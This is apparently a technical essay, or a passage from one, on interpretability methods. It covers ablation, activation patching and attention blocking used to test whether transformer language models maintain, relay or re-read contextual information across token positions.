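A persistent feature is active at both positions, so both projections are normally positive and removing the feature has to lower the product. The control feature is active at the start of the run but doesn't persist, so its projection at $e$ is usually close to zero and removing it changes little. The experiment is still useful for measuring how much of the similarity between activations a feature accounts for.

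The persistent features were also larger than the controls. In Gemma 2 9B on Wikipedia text, removing a persistent feature took away a median of 1.2 percent of the activation's squared length, compared with 0.29 percent for a control. Size alone doesn't explain the contrast, though. If the effect were proportional to the amount removed, a control would have produced about a quarter of the 3.0 percent fall for that model and text, or roughly 0.75 percent, but the measured effect was 0.0 percent.

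Neither study can show that a model carries the information forward or uses it. The local reader and the holder from the earlier example have identical autocorrelations, and removing the direction from their saved activations reduces both autocorrelations to zero. Cagnetta and Acevedo call autocorrelation a passive measure and propose studying how it relates to a model's response when someone disturbs the model's earlier activations.

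Repeating the same removal while the model runs wouldn't be enough, because in Gemma 2 9B they removed features after the last of the 42 layers, where no attention remains to pass the change to another position.

### Deleting the direction while the model runs

An informative ablation has to delete the direction at some positions, let the model continue, and measure the effect at others. In the earlier example, the "legal notice" direction averaged 2.2 in the parking paragraph, or 1.2 after a recipe. Suppose the experimenter deletes the direction at tokens 300 to 329 and then examines tokens 340 to 360. The share of the legal signal that is present at a later token $u$ is

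$$G(u)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[d\cdot h_u^{\text{ablated}}]-b_u}{\mathbb{E}[d\cdot h_u^{\text{intact}}]-b_u}$$

where $b_u$ is the projection at the same token after the recipe. If the ablation lowers the projection from 2.2 to 1.6, $G$ is 0.4. The signal has then regrown to 40 percent of its normal strength after the deleted stretch. The experimenter also measures how much worse the model predicts the text there:

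$$\Delta L(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\text{intact}}(x_{u+1})-\log p_{\text{ablated}}(x_{u+1})\big]$$

The choice of layers can determine the result. If the experimenter deletes the direction only after layer 12, the layer-12 activations at all other positions stay the same, because attention cannot carry the change to other positions until layer 13. Measuring regrowth at layer 12 would therefore give $G=1$ under every explanation. Even in deeper layers, token 340 retains any information it received by layer 12. The deletion should therefore begin where the direction first appears. It should also continue through the later layers, because attention could otherwise copy the information back to the positions where it was deleted. This requires finding the corresponding direction in each layer, since it may change with depth.

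*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) shows how a late ablation can fail to detect information that has already moved between positions. The experimenters gave the model three-digit additions and set the output of attention to zero at every position, from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy collapsed if they started at layer 16 or earlier but hardly changed if they started at layer 17 or later. The information needed for the answer had reached the final token by then, so deleting it from earlier positions after layer 16 would have made little difference to the answers, even if those positions had supplied it.

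The transfer can also happen in much earlier layers. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a ten-layer transformer without MLPs on arithmetic sequences, corrupted some of the numbers, and restored the original activations at chosen positions. In the lowest layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the score of the right answer about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By layers 3 and 4, restoring the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect.

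### What regrowth would mean

The experimenter should run the ablation twice. In one run, the later tokens can attend to the whole notice. In the other, the experimenter blocks their attention to everything before token 300. For the parking paragraph, the routes predict:

| Route | Whole notice accessible | Text before token 300 blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Local recomputation | No legal signal, even before the deletion | No legal signal |
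| Re-reading of the title or clauses | Signal regrows | Signal stays low |
| Relay through tokens 300 to 329 | Signal stays low | Signal stays low |
| Relay through an earlier position, such as the last legal full stop | Signal regrows | Signal stays low |
| Retrieval on demand | No persistent signal to delete | No persistent signal, but predictions that need the earlier text get worse |

Real models may combine these routes. If the heads at token 340 get 60 percent of the legal signal from the deleted positions and 40 percent from the title, $G$ should be about 0.4 when the whole notice is accessible.

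If the model recomputes the direction from nearby text, the direction should return within a few words in an ordinary legal clause, even with the earlier text blocked. If the whole notice is accessible, the direction's return does little to distinguish local recomputation from re-reading, because either could cause it. With the earlier text blocked, how much of the direction returns indicates how far local evidence is enough.

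That interpretation assumes that the blocking works. The positions where the direction was deleted have attended to the title and may still hold information from it in other directions, which could reach later tokens through attention. Limiting each token's attention to a short window doesn't solve this either. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) includes experiments with such windows and notes that information can still travel further through stacked layers. With a window of ten earlier tokens, information could travel up to 260 positions through Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers.

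Selective restoration could separate relay from re-reading more directly. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studies models with several parallel residual streams at each position. The experimenters set two of the streams to zero, restored one from the original run, and measured how close the predictions came to the originals. If restoring either stream alone recovers the predictions, the two are redundant. For the privacy notice, an experimenter could delete the legal signal both before token 300 and in tokens 300 to 329, then restore it in one of the two places. Recovery at token 340 after restoring the signal only before token 300 would indicate re-reading, or a relay through one of those earlier positions. Recovery after restoring it only in tokens 300 to 329 would indicate a relay through those tokens.

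Prediction loss helps show whether the model used the information. If $G$ falls and the loss rises at tokens 340 to 360, the later positions probably depended on the information that the deleted positions held. If $G$ falls but the loss does not rise, the model may have carried the information without needing it for those predictions. If $G$ stays near 1 but the loss rises, the deletion probably disrupted some other computation. The loss would also rise if a later token retrieved something on demand from a deleted position, so a rise alone does not show that the model actively maintained the information.

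*transformer dynamics a neuro inspired approach to mechinterp* describes similar neuroscience experiments, in which pulses of light push the activity of a group of neurons off its normal course and the activity then returns. Such a return suggests that the dynamics stabilise the activity in a recurrent network, but a direction can return in a transformer simply because the model processes the same text at the next position. The experiment therefore also needs the run with blocked access.

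### The closest published ablations

No published experiment appears to have ablated slow directions or persistent SAE features while the model was running and measured whether they return at later positions. Luo and colleagues' experiment on prompt injections studied the most similar features, but it added a direction instead of deleting one. Tigges and colleagues deleted a direction at the commas of one-sentence film reviews, but they measured the final classification, not whether the direction returned.

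*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a useful template for the controls. It identifies a group of attention heads that write a token's position into a 20-dimensional subspace, and removes that subspace from the heads' outputs while the model runs. Position changes steadily along a text, so a direction that encodes it could count as slow.

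Removing the position subspace raised the next-token loss by 0.0117 nats. Removing the same subspace from layer-1 heads that do not write to it raised the loss by only 0.0003 nats, and removing a random subspace of the same size raised it by 0.0011 nats. The effect was therefore specific to both the heads and the directions.

The change in loss also varied by token type, rising by 0.028 nats for tokens inside numbers, 0.016 for tokens that begin a word, and only 0.002 for punctuation, but falling by 0.006 for later pieces of a word. The later heads whose attention changed most were mainly in layer 2.

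Ablating the legal direction would need the same kind of breakdown. If 2 percent of tokens depend on legal register, and the ablation raises the loss on each by 0.3 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.006 nats. The experimenter should therefore measure the loss on words such as "hereinafter" separately.

The position experiment also shows why a rise in loss is not enough to tell where information came from. The model uses the position signal, but it does not need to carry position forward, because its input includes a position vector at every token.

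### Activations that ordinary text never produces

An ablation can raise the loss because it gives later layers an activation unlike any they received in training. If the legal direction averages 5 in legal clauses and 1 in recipes, deleting it sets the value to 0, which may be lower than ordinary text ever produces. A gentler intervention sets the projection to the average for recipes:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + (\mu-d\cdot h_t)\,d, \qquad \mu=1$$

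The result may still be unnatural in a clause full of legal phrases, where the rest of the activation conflicts with the new value. This is less of a problem in the parking paragraph, because its wording fits either kind of document.

Cagnetta and Acevedo note that the first token of a sample, and occasionally one other, has an activation ten to a hundred times longer than that of any other token. Removing even a small share of such an activation could delete more than the whole of an ordinary one, so an experimenter should leave these tokens' activations unchanged.

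Garg and Beck's results suggest a way to check for abnormal responses. They moved activations in steps from their normal state towards the state that corrupted text produces, and compared each change in the output with a straight-line prediction. At a quarter of the distance, the prediction error was about twice as large when the model failed on an input as when it recovered, and at the full distance it was about four times as large. An experimenter could similarly remove 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of a direction and see whether the score of the correct next token changes in proportion. A sudden jump near 100 percent could mean that the ablation is causing damage unrelated to the missing information.

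### Later layers compensating for the damage

A model can also compensate for an ablation, so the loss may barely rise even if the model normally uses the direction. Garg and Beck summarise earlier work on this "Hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when an experimenter disables one layer. One cause is normalisation, which rescales each activation before the next computation. If the deleted part was 10 percent of the activation's squared length, normalisation enlarges everything else by about 5 percent. Another cause is neurons that normally counteract a signal and do so less when it is gone.

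In their own ten-layer model, disabling four, six or all eight attention heads in one layer left accuracy on corrupted sequences close to its usual level, on average across the layers they tested. Recovery therefore didn't depend on any single layer's heads, though those heads may still contribute in an intact run.

Compensation makes regrowth harder to interpret. The model may normally relay "legal notice" through full stops but re-read the title when the full stops no longer hold the information. Regrowth would then show that the model can re-read the title, not that it usually does. Keeping every attention weight at its value from the intact run would stop heads from shifting attention to other positions, but MLPs and normalisation could still compensate. *Ablate and Rescue* took a similar precaution by freezing the weights that mix the parallel streams before setting any stream to zero.

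### Directions that overlap with other information

Removing a direction may unavoidably delete other information along with the persistent information. In Gemma-2-2B, the slow subspace includes the first PCA direction, so deleting the whole subspace would also remove the largest source of variation in the activations. The author concludes that deleting the slow directions removes something many computations use, not an isolated module.

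SAE features overlap too. If two unit directions have a cosine of 0.3, deleting one also removes 9 percent of the other's squared length. A deletion can also remove too little. If the model encodes "legal notice" along several overlapping directions, later layers may recover it from those that remain. The deleted direction could then reappear even though the experimenter had blocked the earlier text and the nearby text contained no legal language.

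A running value, such as a count, may occupy more than one direction. Anthropic researchers found that a model represents the number of characters in the current line along a strongly curved path in a low-dimensional subspace (Transformer Circuits Thread). Deleting one direction would distort only part of the count's range, so an ablation would have to remove the whole subspace.

Deleting random directions is a weak control for deleting slow ones, because it usually removes much less of the activation. A better control would be to delete fast directions that remove the same amount of variance from the same positions. If this raises the loss at later tokens as much as deleting the slow directions does, the result is little evidence of persistence, even if the slow directions do not regrow.

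## Changing earlier positions and watching later ones

Deleting a direction can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the missing information. Experimenters can avoid much of that disturbance by instead replacing the activations at an earlier position with those from a slightly different text. If the legal direction in the parking paragraph weakens when the title's activations are replaced with those from a recipe, the model was using information from the title when it processed the paragraph.

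### Patching, blocking and word swaps

Activation patching needs two runs on texts of equal length, here a notice and a recipe that both contain the parking paragraph at the same place. The experimenter then repeats the run on the notice, but overwrites the activations at a set of earlier positions $S$ with those from the recipe. For a later token $u$ in the parking paragraph, the share of the legal signal that depends on $S$ is

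$$P_S(u)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[d\cdot h_u^{\text{notice}}]-\mathbb{E}[d\cdot h_u^{\text{patched}}]}{\mathbb{E}[d\cdot h_u^{\text{notice}}]-\mathbb{E}[d\cdot h_u^{\text{recipe}}]}$$

A value of 1 means that the patch alone lowers the projection to its level in the recipe, and 0 means that the patch makes no difference. Patching the whole vector at the source is safer than patching only its component along $d$, because attention can change the direction that encodes the information.

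Attention blocking prevents a head from attending to chosen source positions but leaves the activations there unchanged. The experimenter sets the score for each blocked pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax converts scores into weights, which makes the weight $A_{u,i}$ zero. The remaining weights still add up to one, so they increase. If a head normally gives the title 40 percent of its attention, blocking the title multiplies all its other weights by about 1.67. This can shift the projection even if the title held nothing relevant.

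A token perturbation changes a word in the text and lets the model run normally, so every activation is one that real text can produce. But the changed word can affect every later position through every layer, so the method shows that information reached a later position without showing which path it took through the model.

### A 200-token passage with its topic in the first sentence

Suppose the minutes of a club meeting are 200 tokens long. The first sentence, which is 15 tokens long, says that the club is a chess club. The rest covers the hire of a room, a lost key and the date of the next meeting, and would suit any club. A second version differs only in having "swimming" in place of "chess". If $d$ is a direction that separates texts about chess from texts about swimming, the signal $D(u)$ at token $u$ is the average difference in projection onto $d$ between the two versions, as in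 the earlier comparison of the same passage after different contexts.

From token 16 onwards the two versions have the same words, so any signal there must come from the first sentence. To find how that signal reaches the end, the experimenter divides the passage into the first sentence, the middle (tokens 16 to 150) and the end (tokens 151 to 200), then measures $D$ in the end while blocking attention in three different ways. Each block applies to every end token in every layer, but the end tokens can still attend to one another.

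| Route | Signal with no block | First sentence blocked | Middle blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local recomputation | None | None | None | None |
| Re-reading of the first sentence | Full | None | Full | None |
| Relay through the middle | Full | Full | None | None |
| Re-reading and relay, each able to replace the other | Full | Full | Full | None |

Local recomputation predicts no signal in this passage because nothing near the later tokens distinguishes chess from swimming. In ordinary minutes full of openings and endgames, it predicts that the projection stays high under all three blocks. The last column checks the block itself. With both sources cut off, the model receives identical input from the end of the passage in the two versions, so any remaining signal would mean that the block leaks.

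Real results will probably be mixtures. Suppose the signal is 1.0 with nothing blocked, 0.7 with the first sentence blocked, 0.4 with the middle blocked and 0 with both blocked. The separate losses are 0.3 and 0.6, which total 0.9, but the joint loss is 1.0. The remaining 0.1 is redundant because either source can supply it when the other is blocked. If the separate losses added up to more than the joint loss, part of the signal would need both sources.

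Blocking attention to the first sentence can't distinguish re-reading from a relay that starts within the end of the passage. Token 151 might read "chess" from the first sentence and pass it to later tokens. To test this, the experimenter could block attention to the middle and let only token 151 attend to the first sentence. Any signal at token 190 would then have to come through token 151.

Many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is, so blocking it would disrupt those heads. The disruption affects both versions, so much of it cancels out of $D$, but it would be better to put a few unrelated tokens before the passage and leave them visible.

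A variant of patching can distinguish re-reading from relay without blocking any head's access to earlier positions. Tokens at the end of the text read the keys and values of earlier positions, so the experimenter can combine the first sentence's keys and values from the swimming version with the middle's from the chess version, or the reverse. The middle has the same words in both versions, so its keys and values differ only in what its positions gathered from the first sentence. The projection at the end should match the version used for the first sentence under re-reading, and the version used for the middle under relay.

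### Why the layer of the intervention matters

Suppose tokens in the middle read "chess" from the first sentence in layers 5 to 8, and tokens at the end read it from the middle in layers 12 to 15. Patching the first sentence after layer 3 changes what both the middle and the end receive. Patching it after layer 10 does nothing, because the middle tokens have already copied the information. Patching the middle after layer 3 fails because its tokens then read "chess" from the unpatched first sentence, but patching it after layer 10 would work.

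If the end instead re-read the first sentence in layers 12 to 15, patching that sentence after layer 10 would still have an effect. The layer at which patching a source stops having an effect can therefore help separate re-reading from relay. But re-reading in layers 5 to 8 would end at the same depth as the first step of the relay, so telling them apart would also require patching the middle.

Blocking attention raises the same issue. If the experimenter blocks attention to the first sentence only in layer 12, a head in layer 13 may fetch the same information. Blocking it in every layer shows whether the model depends on it at all, and blocking narrower bands of layers can then show which layers use it.

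### Lookbacks as retrieval on demand

The lookback study by Prakash and colleagues shows what patching can reveal and how easily it can give a misleading null result. Each story has two characters and two containers. For example, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model must say what one character believes a container holds. If the characters can't see each other's actions, the right answer about the other character's container is "unknown". The main analysis used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, and each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly.

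According to their account, the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which encodes whether it came first or second. Attention copies the IDs of Carla and her container to the token "coffee", where they act as an address. When a question mentions Carla and her container, attention copies the same IDs to the final token, where they act as a pointer. A head computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. In the notation used earlier, the score

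$$\big(h_{\text{pointer}}W_Q\big)\cdot\big(h_{\text{address}}W_K\big)$$

is high where the two match, so the head attends to "coffee" and brings back the information stored beside the address. Prakash and colleagues call this information the payload, and the whole operation a lookback.

Answering a question takes two lookbacks. The first returns the drink's ordering ID, here "second". The next lookback uses that ID as a new pointer to fetch the word "coffee".

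To test this, the researchers paired each story with another that reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks. In their example, the answer to the original story is "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the answer to the other story is "tea", the first drink mentioned there. They copied the activation at the final token from the tea story into the run on the coffee story. When they patched after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they patched between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is the answer to neither story.

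The account predicts "beer." In those layers, the final token holds a reference to the first drink but not the drink itself. The model carries that reference into the coffee story, where the first drink is beer. The word for the drink therefore reaches the final token only between layers 52 and 56. Patching only a small subspace of the activation, selected by a trained mask, had the same effects.

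They traced the earlier steps in the same way, working backwards. They replaced the activations at the two drink tokens with those from a story whose sentences were in reverse order, which flipped the answer most reliably in layers 33 to 38. The character and object tokens carried their own ordering IDs in layers 20 to 34. Patching those tokens had the predicted effect only if the researchers also froze the drink tokens. Otherwise, the patch changed both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched and the answer stayed the same.

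Other stories added a sentence about visibility, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The researchers took stories in which one character could not see the other, patched in activations from stories in which the character could, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink:

| Positions patched | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
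| Question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, because patching the visibility sentence changes only the address and patching the later tokens changes only the pointer. Someone who patched only the visibility sentence at layer 27 would have wrongly concluded that later tokens didn't depend on that sentence. In the chess passage, the experimenter should therefore patch the first sentence and the middle together as well as separately.

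The lookback for the drink is retrieval on demand, because the drink's identity stays at its own token until the question makes clear which drink is needed. The main experiments didn't test the tokens in between for a persistent "coffee" direction, so they don't rule one out, but the lookback works without one.

The visibility lookback is less clear. According to the researchers, a copy of the visibility reference reaches the tokens after the visibility sentence, so some direction that encodes it might be active at many of them. But they patched all the question and answer tokens at once, so the results don't show whether each token has its own copy or whether the copies share a direction.

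### Concepts that Claude is disposed to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied a set of directions defined by their effect on the model's words. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers number its layers from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth.

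Their method, the Jacobian lens, asks how a small change to an activation would affect what the model goes on to say. For layer $\ell$, they compute the average matrix

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

over one thousand prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. It converts an activation in layer $\ell$ into its approximate effect on the last layer. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which normally turns last-layer activations into scores for words, gives

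$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the activation pushes the model toward outputting it, now or later. Each row of $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction for one token, so each layer has, for example, a "spider" direction and a "chess" direction.

The lens's average combines effects on later positions with the effect at the same position, so it doesn't measure carried information alone. The researchers report that their qualitative results held up when they counted only the same-position effect. A high score for "chess" at token 160 therefore doesn't show where "chess" came from.

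To measure persistence, Gurnee and colleagues counted how often the same token ranked first in the lens at positions $t$ and $t+\Delta$, then compared this with the rate for activations in shuffled order. The excess over the shuffled rate was near zero in early layers, rose sharply at about layer 38, was largest in the middle layers, and fell again near the end, where the lens mostly shows the next word of the output. They interpret the high values as reflecting abstract content that persists across tokens.

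Like the other autocorrelations, these values don't show whether the model carried a concept forward or inferred it anew at each token.

### Why steering shows reading and not holding

Many of the study's causal tests swap one concept for another. For the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers put the two lens directions for "spider" and "ant" into a matrix $V$, read off the activation's coordinates $c$ along them, exchanged those coordinates, and wrote them back:

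$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the swap, and everything outside the two directions stays the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap made the new answer the model's top choice in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5.

These swaps show that later layers use the concept. They don't show that the model carried it from earlier positions, because the researchers made the exchange at every position, including the one where the model answers. The same limitation applies to steering in general, in which an experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to an activation. If $s$ is the score of some answer at position $u$, steering at $u$ measures

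$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial(d\cdot h_u)}$$

which is how strongly the later layers read the direction once it is there. Whether the direction's value at $u$ came from an earlier position $t$ depends on a different quantity:

$$\frac{\partial(d\cdot h_u)}{\partial h_t}, \qquad t<u$$

Steering along a direction could have a large effect even if the network rebuilt that direction from the current token alone, with no dependence on earlier positions. The steering test on slow features of prompt injections measured only the steering effect.

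Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that a concept can be present without affecting what the model does. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one across the tokens of the accompanying question. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. So if "Spanish" persists through a text, that doesn't show that the model relies on this direction to keep writing in Spanish.

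### Evidence that concepts cross positions

Some of their other tests do make a change at one place and look for an effect at another. In one, the researchers told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. They added the lens direction for a concept, such as "lightning", across the user's message only. They then started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model complete it. The model named the injected concept in most trials.

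Since no one altered the activations in the reply, the concept must have come from the user's message. But we can infer little from this about whether the concept persisted in between. The injection didn't make the model say "lightning" at other points in its reply. We would expect this if the model retrieved the concept when the sentence called for it, but also if the concept persisted throughout the reply without affecting the other words.

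The researchers also looked for the attention heads responsible. A head transforms what it reads by a combined matrix $W_{OV}$, the product of its value and output matrices. They measured how much more each head's $W_{OV}$ amplified lens directions than random directions, and how much closer it mapped each lens direction to itself than to the other lens directions. They called the top 1 percent of heads in the middle layers on these two measures "broadcast heads".

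These heads matter because information can change direction as it moves between positions. A head that roughly preserves directions can take "chess" from one position and write it in much the same direction at another, so a measure based on fixed directions would still detect the concept.

In the layers where switching off the broadcast heads affected the lens most, 67 percent of its original top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 percent after switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The model's top prediction for the next word changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the control. In the injection experiment, the model named the concept in 9 percent of trials, down from 54 percent.

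This is good evidence that the heads carry concepts between positions, but it doesn't establish how far, since a head that gathers "chess" from "bishop" two words back would also count as a broadcast head. Letting these heads attend only to the last ten tokens, instead of switching them off completely, would show how much of the lens's content depends on more distant text. Combining that restriction with the chess passage could then distinguish re-reading from relay.

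An experiment with lists bears more directly on what happens once the nearby text no longer supports a word. The model read lists of 80 words, and at each comma the researchers recorded which list words ranked in the lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked there at a time, and older ones dropped out. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list ranked there after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read.

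A word such as "shark" can therefore persist in the lens throughout a list of animals because each new animal makes related animals appear, rather than because the model has retained information about the shark. When a list switched category, the old category disappeared from the lens within a few words. As with spliced sentences, the model may have dropped information that was no longer useful, so the lists can't show that it never maintains a concept. But they give no evidence that concepts stay active by default without support from recent words.

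A copying task shows more clearly that a model can represent concepts that the words at hand don't support. The researchers asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall." Midway through "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in the lens over a range of layers. In a harder version, the model had to evaluate $3^2-2$ while copying, and "nine" appeared in the lens, followed by "seven" in later layers. Without such an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared.

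These results extend the earlier experiments on thinking about an unrelated word, because "seven" isn't in the instruction and the model had to compute it. But a trial counted as a success if the target ranked first at any position in any layer, so a single brief appearance would be enough. The model may also have recomputed the sum from the instruction at later positions, instead of carrying the answer forward from earlier ones.

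Gurnee and colleagues doubt that a transformer needs to keep concepts active. They write that attention can retrieve earlier representations from anywhere in the context, so the workspace doesn't have to maintain and propagate state. They compare this to activity-silent accounts of human working memory. Even without that need, a transformer could still learn in training to re-read or relay a topic at every token if doing so helped with many predictions.

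### Integration windows

Neuroscientists use the term "integration window" for the stretch of past input that affects a neural response. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, brought the idea to language models with a word-swap procedure. They took sequences of 600 words, replaced one word with another that was probable in the same context, and measured how much each unit's activation changed at later positions. A unit here is a single component of a layer's activation. If $a_i$ is its activation on sequence $i$ and $a_i^{k*}$ its activation after a swap at position $k$, its window is

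$$\theta[\Delta]=\frac{1}{IK}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|a_i[k+\Delta]-a_i^{k*}[k+\Delta]\big|$$

where $I$ is the number of sequences and $K$ the number of swaps. They divided this by its value at $\Delta=0$, where the effect was always largest. In the smallest GPT-2, a mixture of two curves gave the best fit in every layer:

$$\theta_{\text{norm}}[\Delta]\approx c(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)e^{-b\Delta}$$

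The exponential part fades within a few words, but the power law has a long tail. The median weight $c$ on the power law rose from 0.108 in layer 1 to 0.274 in layer 11, and the median exponent $a$ fell from 1.022 in layer 3 to 0.512 in layer 12. With $c=0.25$, the tail at a distance of 100 words would be 0.2 percent of the immediate effect if $a=1.022$ and 2.4 percent if $a=0.512$. An untrained model showed no such decline with distance.

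Unlike autocorrelation, this measure is causal, so it shows that activations in later layers depend on distant words. But it is poorly suited to finding a maintained topic, because replacing one probable word with another usually leaves the topic unchanged, and the rest of the passage continues to support it. The measure also takes the absolute change in each unit, so it counts changes in any direction. For the chess passage, the experimenter would swap the one word that states the topic and measure the signed change along the topic direction, as $D(u)$ does.

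Skrill and Norman-Haignere also built sequences from five 12-word sentences, removed all punctuation and capital letters, and plotted how much swapping the word at one position affected each later position. In later layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA, a swapped word had less influence across a sentence boundary than distance alone would explain.

A newer measurement looks at predictions instead of activations. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, kept the last $w$ words of a 100-word context and removed, shuffled or randomly replaced the rest. They compared the resulting next-word probabilities $M$ with the probabilities $N$ from the intact context:

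$$\text{Deficit}(w,d)=\text{JS}(N_{w,d},M_{w,d})$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Here, $d$ is the number of words since the sentence began. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the deficit shrank as the window grew and dropped sharply when the window reached back past the start of the sentence.

Removing the last punctuation mark almost eliminated this sentence effect, which seems to conflict with the boundaries that Skrill and Norman-Haignere found in text without punctuation. Both findings could be right, because activations may respond to a boundary that has little influence on the next word.

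The deficit could help an experimenter decide how many words to count as local evidence. If adding words 11 to 20 hardly changes the predictions for a kind of text, a ten-word window is defensible for the information those predictions use. But a small deficit wouldn't rule out a persistent direction, since the model may carry a topic that the next word doesn't depend on. A large deficit could arise because the model retrieves earlier information on demand.

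### Whether correlation predicts response

Cagnetta and Acevedo's proposal to compare autocorrelations with responses to disturbances comes from physics. In a physical system at equilibrium, the correlations in ordinary fluctuations predict how the system will respond to a weak push. A transformer isn't such a system, so they ask whether layers with longer-range correlations also pass small disturbances over longer distances, rather than assuming that they do.

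For a single direction, the response at lag $\tau$ could be

$$R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\big(d\cdot h_t^{\ell'}\big)}{\partial\big(d\cdot h_{t-\tau}^{\ell}\big)}\right], \qquad \ell'>\ell$$

The measurement has to come from a later layer than the disturbance, because attention passes information between positions only from one layer to the next. Cagnetta and Acevedo mention the Jacobian lens as a promising tool for this kind of work. The lens pools derivatives across all distances between $t$ and $t'$, so the researchers would have to average them separately for each distance to get the response at each lag.

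Correlation and response can differ. The local reader from the earlier example has an autocorrelation of 0.43 at lag 10, but changing the cue ten tokens back has no effect on its activation, so its response is zero. By contrast, the attention head described earlier, which keeps a running average with weights that shrink by 4 percent per token, has a response of 0.04 at lag 0 and still 0.027 at lag 10. Retrieval on demand can produce a strong response at one distant token with no long correlation in between, the opposite of the local reader's pattern.

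Comparing directions within a layer would be more informative than comparing across layers, which would again be weak evidence because autocorrelations and integration windows both tend to lengthen with depth. In Gemma-2-2B, an experimenter could disturb directions with timescales of 50 tokens and of 1 token at the same position, then check whether the slow ones respond over longer distances. The test should include neutral passages such as the chess club's minutes, because in ordinary text the new evidence at each token may hide the effect of a small disturbance even if the model carries the topic forward.

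## Models trained on data with known hidden variables

Web text has no labels for its hidden variables, such as a legal register, so nobody can say exactly how much evidence of them a passage contains. But researchers who write the process that generates artificial text know the hidden variable behind every token, and they can calculate how much any stretch of tokens reveals about it. If a position encodes a variable that the nearby tokens don't reveal, attention must have brought the information from further back.

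### Sentences grown from a tree

Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a transformer on sentences from the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial grammars. To make a sentence, the program picks a root symbol at random from a vocabulary of 32. It replaces the root with a pair of symbols, using one of eight rules for that symbol, and then replaces each symbol in the pair in the same way. After five rounds, the sentence has 32 tokens. Tokens 1 and 2 share a parent, tokens 1 to 4 share a grandparent, and all 32 descend from the root.

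No two symbols can produce the same pair, so tokens 1 and 2 together determine their parent. Anyone who knows the rules can work upwards from a complete sentence to recover all 31 hidden symbols.

The transformer was similar to GPT-2, with five layers and 768 numbers per position. After about a million training steps, its loss was within 0.033 nats per sentence of the theoretical minimum, so it predicted almost as well as the grammar allows. All the results come from one grammar and one training run.

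To find out what each position encodes, Cagnetta and Acevedo approximated its activation as a sum of contributions from individual symbols:

$$\phi_t \approx \sum_Z A_{t,Z}\,e_Z$$

Here $Z$ runs over all 63 symbols in the tree, hidden and visible. The vector $e_Z$ marks which of the 32 possible values $Z$ has, and $A_{t,Z}$ holds one direction for each value. These directions are the code of $Z$ at position $t$, and the code's strength is the share of the activation's variance it accounts for.

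A linear probe instead predicts the variable from the activation, which can be misleading here. If an activation contained only token 1, a probe could still partly recover the parent, because each parent can produce only some tokens. In the joint fit, token 1 would explain the whole activation, so the parent's code would be exactly zero. A non-zero code therefore means that the activation varies with the parent beyond what the other symbols account for individually.

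### What position 3 encodes

At position 3, the codes had these strengths:

| After | Token 3 | Parent of tokens 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 100% | 0% |
| Layer 1 | 91.5% | 5.1% |
| Layer 2 | 34.3% | 48.6% |
| Layer 3 | 33.7% | 41.1% |
| Layer 4 | 34.4% | 20.2% |
| Layer 5 | 13.0% | 7.0% |

Token 3 alone gives very little information about the parent of tokens 1 and 2. On average, eight of the permitted pairs begin with any given token, so token 3 has about eight possible parents. Each of those can follow about eight symbols one level up. The resulting 64 or so combinations are spread over only 32 possible values for the parent of tokens 1 and 2, so few values become much more likely than the rest. The information about that parent at position 3 must therefore have come from tokens 1 and 2 through attention.

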